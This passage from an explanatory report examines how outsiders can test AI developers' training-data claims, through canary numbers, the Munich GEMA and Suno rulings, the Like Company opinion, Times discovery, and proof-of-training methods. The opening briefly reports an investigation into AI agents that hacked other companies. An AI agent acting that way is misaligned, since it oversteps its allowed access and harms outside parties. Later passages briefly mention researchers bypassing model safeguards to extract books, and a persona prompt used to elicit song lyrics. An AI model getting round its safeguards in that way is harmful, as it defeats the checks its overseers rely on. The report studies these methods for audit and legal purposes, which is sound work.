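The office has limited capacity to follow up. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The office also has more urgent work. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a reported investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic into AI agents that hacked other companies, not training data.

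### Checking one summary from the outside

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is a good one to check because GPT-5.2 has returned token probabilities with reasoning turned off, so outsiders have had more tests available than they have for GPT-6 Astra. These are some of its main statements:

| OpenAI's statement | Best outside test | What the test could show |
|---|---|---|
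| More than 10 trillion tokens of text | None | Nothing |
| Strong English coverage and substantial coverage of EU languages | Estimate the mixture from the tokenizer | Rough shares in the tokenizer's data |
| Crawling ended around August 2025 | Ask about later events, with web search off | Whether the model learned from later text |
| Text came from Common Crawl | Look for reproduced passages in the archive | That the claim is plausible |
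| The crawler is designed to obey requests to stay away | Check website logs and plant random numbers | Whether the crawler or the text got through anyway |
| OpenAI filtered out sites known for piracy | Try to extract books | That the model learned a book, but not from which site |
| Commercial licences: "other" | None | Nothing |
| Synthetic data came from OpenAI's own and third-party models | Compare the models' habits | A possible link between two models |

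The statement on size is hard to test and isn't very informative even if it's true. Maynard compared the size bands for eleven models and found GPT-5.5 in the same top band as SmolLM3-3B, an open model with only three billion weights.

The statement on languages can be tested, but almost any result would fit it. If GPT-5.2 still uses GPT-4o's tokenizer, Hayase and colleagues' estimate of 28.1% English and 39% other languages agrees with OpenAI's description. Half as much French or twice as much German would also agree, because OpenAI wrote "substantial" without giving a number.

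Claims about dates are easier to contradict. If GPT-5.2 repeatedly gave correct answers about unpredictable events from October 2025, without web search or any hint in the prompt, it must have learned from text written after they happened. But that wouldn't contradict OpenAI's statement about the data as a whole, which says only that "some data" was "collected no later than August 2025" and is literally true even if other data came later. OpenAI is more definite about the crawling period, "approximately 2018 – August 2025", but that period doesn't cover material it got from users or contractors.

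Comparing two summaries can also raise questions. OpenAI says its crawling for GPT-6 Astra began around March 2013, five years earlier than for GPT-5.2. Both dates could be right if OpenAI added an older collection to the newer model. The only crawler it names for GPT-5.2 is GPTBot, which it announced in August 2023, so it's unclear from the summary who or what did the crawling for the first five years. The AI Office could ask OpenAI about this without running any tests.

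### Testing whether a crawler obeys

A website owner can ask crawlers to stay away by listing them in a robots.txt file. OpenAI states that its crawler, GPTBot, is designed to follow these instructions, and that the company also applies them, where available, to public web datasets collected by others.

The owner can check the first part without using the model. OpenAI publishes the IP addresses its crawlers use, so the site's visitor logs show whether a genuine GPTBot opened a forbidden page. This check would miss a crawler that used a different name and address.

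To test the second part, the owner could plant a different random number for each visitor:

1. Block GPTBot in robots.txt but allow Common Crawl's crawler.
2. Put one number in the pages served to Common Crawl and another in the pages served to everyone else.
3. When a new model appears, check whether it finds either number more probable than random alternatives.

If the model recognised the Common Crawl number, the developer probably used Common Crawl's copy despite the block. If it recognised the other number, the text probably came through an ordinary visitor or an undeclared crawler.

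The test comes too late for GPT-5.2 and has the usual limits of planted text, so a failure to recognise either number would not show that OpenAI had obeyed.

### The Munich ruling on song lyrics

GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, sued two OpenAI companies over well-known German songs, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and "Bochum". According to Förster (2026), GEMA told ChatGPT that it was an expert on song lyrics and asked for the words of a particular song, and ChatGPT reproduced them exactly or almost exactly.

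OpenAI did not dispute that its training data included the lyrics, but it argued that the model did not contain them, because a model stores no specific texts and only reflects what it has learned from the data as a whole. It also argued that the user who writes the prompt is responsible for the output.

On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court I ruled for GEMA on copyright. According to a headnote to the judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), comparing a work with the output of a simple prompt can convince a court that a model has memorised it. PwC reports that the judges ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were long and complex. A long reproduced passage is good evidence of training for the same reason.

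The simplicity of the prompts also mattered. If GEMA had pasted in most of a song and asked for the last line, OpenAI could have argued that the prompt supplied the text. That argument was weak because GEMA's prompts contained little more than the song's title.

The court held that memorised lyrics are a copy under German law even though the model stores them only as probabilities spread over many weights. CMS's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* explains that the copy need not be directly readable, as long as someone can make it perceptible with a prompt. Errors in the output didn't help OpenAI, because the lyrics were still recognisable. The court also rejected OpenAI's defence under the exception for text and data mining, which allows copying for automated analysis. But it dismissed GEMA's claim that the outputs violated the songwriters' personal rights.

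The ruling shows that a court can decide a dispute about memorisation from a model's outputs alone. It is weaker support for using outputs to prove that a text was in the training data, since OpenAI didn't contest training on the lyrics. GEMA also didn't have to show which website the lyrics came from, because the court treated the copy inside the model as an infringement in itself.

OpenAI's appeal is pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich, according to *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. If the higher court decides that memorised text isn't a copy in the legal sense, the model's outputs would still be good evidence about training, but GEMA might lose much of its case.

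GEMA won again before the same regional court on 31 July 2026, this time against the music generator Suno. *KI-Urteil* (2026) reports that Suno denied copying the works directly but admitted using songs including "Forever Young" during development. The LG München I (2026) ordered Suno not to copy five songs and the refrain of a sixth, including for training in the United States. That ruling isn't final either. In both cases, GEMA had less to prove because of the developer's admission or silence.

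### When a chatbot repeats an article it may not have trained on

Like Company, a Hungarian press publisher, sued Google after the Gemini chatbot answered questions using content from its articles, including one about bringing dolphins to Lake Balaton. The Hungarian court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the chatbot's answers and the model's training infringed the publisher's rights.

Advocate General Szpunar advised the court on 3 November 2026 not to answer the training questions (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). He considered them hypothetical because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on the articles. He accepted, however, that the chatbot had presumably used the articles to answer users.

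The two conclusions are compatible because a chatbot can search the web, open an article and put its text into the prompt, whether or not the model was trained on that article. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Reflections on AG Szpunar’s Opinion in Like Company* calls this distinction between search and training a central feature of the opinion. To make a case about training, the publisher would have needed to test the model with search turned off, preferably on distinctive passages that few other sites had copied.

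An advocate general's opinion does not bind the Court of Justice, which has yet to rule. But the opinion shows how a court may respond when a publisher offers no evidence that distinguishes training from search.

### From outputs to the data itself

In the United States, outputs have helped plaintiffs gain access to the training data. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, it attached 100 examples in which GPT-4 had reproduced long parts of *Times* articles. OpenAI replied that the newspaper had used deceptive prompts and needed tens of thousands of attempts. This is a serious argument that ordinary users would rarely see such outputs, but it does little to show that the model wasn't trained on the articles.

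US civil procedure lets each side demand relevant records from the other once a case is under way. By November 2024, OpenAI had set up two virtual machines on which lawyers and experts for the *Times* and other newspapers could search its training data. They had spent more than 150 hours searching when OpenAI engineers erased the results on one machine. OpenAI recovered much of the material but not the folder structure or the original file names, which the newspapers said they needed to work out where OpenAI had used their articles. The newspapers said they had no reason to think the deletion was deliberate.

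The episode shows why training data is better evidence than a model's output, and how fragile access to that data can be. A copy of an article in the training files directly proves membership, and its file name or folder may also identify the source dataset.

Internal records mattered even more in a case that authors brought against Anthropic, and Claude's outputs hardly mattered. The authors didn't claim that Claude had given users infringing copies of their books. Judge William Alsup found in June 2025 that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. He ruled that training on books was fair use, a US exception to copyright, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. Anthropic had also bought and scanned millions of printed books, so even a perfect membership test could not have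 separated the lawful conduct from the unlawful.

### How much certainty each step requires

To win a US civil case, a claimant generally has to show that the claim is more likely true than not. In the example of the publisher with 10,000 works, 100 of which the developer used, a work flagged by the test had only a 26% chance of having been used, so the test alone wouldn't be enough to prove a claim over any particular title. But the number of flagged works could be a good reason to let an expert search the files for all of them.

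| Kind of evidence | Reasonable next step | What it could settle by itself |
|---|---|---|
| An odd token or a habit in the outputs | More tests | Little about the model's data |
| A membership score with an uncertain error rate | A complaint or a question to the developer | Little |
| A recognised random number planted in advance | A formal demand for records | That the marked text, or a copy, was in the training data |
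| Long verbatim text from a simple prompt, with search off | A lawsuit or a search of the files | That the model memorised the text |
| Download logs, contracts or testimony | A ruling or settlement | How the developer got the text and what it knew |

However, a regulator should need some evidence before starting an inquiry. If it demanded records after every strange answer from a model, developers would spend a lot of money responding to false alarms, and a unit of 36 people could not read the replies. A complaint is more credible if it includes the prompts, the number of attempts, the tests that found nothing, and the results on comparable texts that the developer can't have trained on.

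### The dispute over access

Auditors who favour external tests argue that the developer can't choose the evidence. It doesn't know which websites carry planted numbers, and it can't withdraw a tokenizer that thousands of people have downloaded. Outsiders can also repeat one another's tests. When a developer states something precise, such as a cutoff date, a few well-designed questions may expose an error.

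Critics reply that this works only for statements that happen to leave a trace. In *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper and colleagues argue that auditors limited to black-box access will miss too much. They want auditors to have white-box access and what they call outside-the-box access, meaning the code, documentation, training data and results of internal tests. Outside-the-box access is more useful for questions about training data, because the weights would allow a better membership test but wouldn't contain a contract or the address of a website.

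External tests of a model are a poor substitute for reading its training files, but they can help an auditor decide which files to read and notice if some are missing. For example, if a model can reproduce a novel that isn't in the dataset its developer hands over, the dataset is incomplete.

Developers have three main objections to wider access. Data selection and filtering affect how good a model is, so a detailed list of the data could help competitors copy the results. xAI makes this argument against the California law. An attacker could also use a list of trusted websites to choose where to plant harmful text for the next model to learn. And training data can contain personal information, including conversations with users.

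These objections are stronger against publication than against confidential inspection, because a court can limit access to named experts, ban copying and keep the data on the developer's machines. Privacy is harder to protect when the records are conversations. In the *Times* case, OpenAI opposed an order to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, but a district judge upheld the order in January 2026. A dispute about newspapers' copyrights therefore reduced the privacy of people who had nothing to do with it, even if only a few lawyers read their conversations.

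Trade secrecy is also a weak reason to withhold some of the facts the EU asks for. A competitor would learn little from the date of a Common Crawl archive, while a publisher could use it to check whether that archive contains its pages. The exact proportions of a data mixture are more sensitive, but neither the EU form nor the California law requires them.

### Ways to verify the data

Besides inspection by experts, a developer could offer a search tool. The Allen Institute for AI offers OLMoTrace for its open OLMo models, which finds word-for-word matches between a model's output and its training text within seconds. A closed developer could build a restricted version in which a publisher submits a passage and receives only "yes" or "no". This would easily settle many questions about whether a passage was in the training data, but the publisher would have to trust that the index was complete.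 An exact search could also miss edited copies, and someone who sent millions of queries could work out much of what the dataset contains.

Cryptography can at least stop a developer from changing its records later. A document's hash, a short code computed from its text, changes completely if someone alters a single letter. The developer can hash every document, then hash the codes in pairs, and repeat this with the results until one code is left. It can publish that final code without revealing any text. To prove later that a document was in the records, the developer shows the document and one code from each level, or about 30 codes for a billion documents. But the developer could have left documents out before it published the code, and the code doesn't show that the model was trained on the documents in the records.

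Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud addressed that last problem in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). They call their goal a proof of training data, meaning a procedure by which a developer convinces a verifier that certain data produced certain weights. In outline, it works like this:

1. The developer commits in advance to the random choices used in training, so that it can't pick convenient ones afterwards.
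2. During training, it saves copies of the model at regular intervals, called checkpoints.
3. It gives the verifier the data in order, the code and the checkpoints.
4. The verifier retrains a few segments from one checkpoint to the next and checks that the weights match, apart from small differences caused by hardware.
5. For the other segments, the verifier checks whether the model predicts the listed text unusually well just after supposedly training on it. Models briefly remember recent text better than older text.

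Step 4 is more likely to detect widespread falsification than a small amount. Suppose training has 1,000 segments and the verifier retrains ten chosen at random. If the developer falsified 300 segments, the chance of picking at least one of them is about 97%. If it falsified only ten, the chance is about 10%. Step 5 is meant to cover the remaining segments without retraining them. A few books hidden among trillions of tokens would be harder to find than a large undisclosed dataset, because their effect on the weights could be too small to distinguish from differences caused by hardware.

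The verifier also has to see the data. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs, could in principle remove this requirement. Kaizen, a system published in 2024, produced such proofs for training an image model with 10 million weights, but took about 15 minutes per training step. Large language models have thousands of times as many weights and train for many steps, so Kaizen is far too slow for them.

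| Method | What it proves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential inspection | What is in the files, and often where it came from | Expert time and a secure place to work |
| Restricted search tool | Whether an exact passage is in the index | Building the index and limiting queries |
| Published hash | That the records haven't changed since publication | Very little |
| Retraining segments | That the listed data produced the model, within limits | Checkpoints, computing power and a trusted verifier |
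| Zero-knowledge proof | The same, without showing the data | Far too much computation for large models |

None of these methods except inspection says much about how the developer obtained a text.

### Can outsiders legally run the tests?

A researcher's legal risk depends on the artifact. Anyone can study a published tokenizer without an account, and website owners can add random numbers to their own pages. Researchers who query a model take more risk because they have to accept the developer's terms. OpenAI's terms of use have prohibited reverse engineering and the automatic extraction of outputs, both of which could describe work in this field. Ahmed and colleagues had to bypass two models' safeguards to recover text from books, which a developer could treat as a further violation.

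A developer can suspend a researcher's account without going to court, so suspension may be a more immediate danger than a lawsuit. Carlini and colleagues had OpenAI's permission for their experiments on hidden sizes, but a test that needs the developer's permission is not independent, because the developer can refuse it or restrict what the researchers publish. OpenAI restricted publication in this case by asking them to withhold two of the sizes.

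In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow rules on disclosing what they find, and not to suspend their accounts. These promises place little burden on developers, but a company that makes them voluntarily can also withdraw them or decide for itself who counts as a good-faith researcher.

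US copyright law offers researchers little extra protection. In October 2024, the Library of Congress refused to exempt research on AI trustworthiness from the ban on bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. The Copyright Office had advised that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from AI companies' control of their own platforms, which an exemption would not change.

The EU's AI Act offers a partial solution. The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and can require the developer to give them access. These experts wouldn't depend on the developer's goodwill, but the Commission decides when to open an evaluation. Anyone else can submit a complaint, but they will usually have to get their evidence from tests that the developer's terms may forbid.
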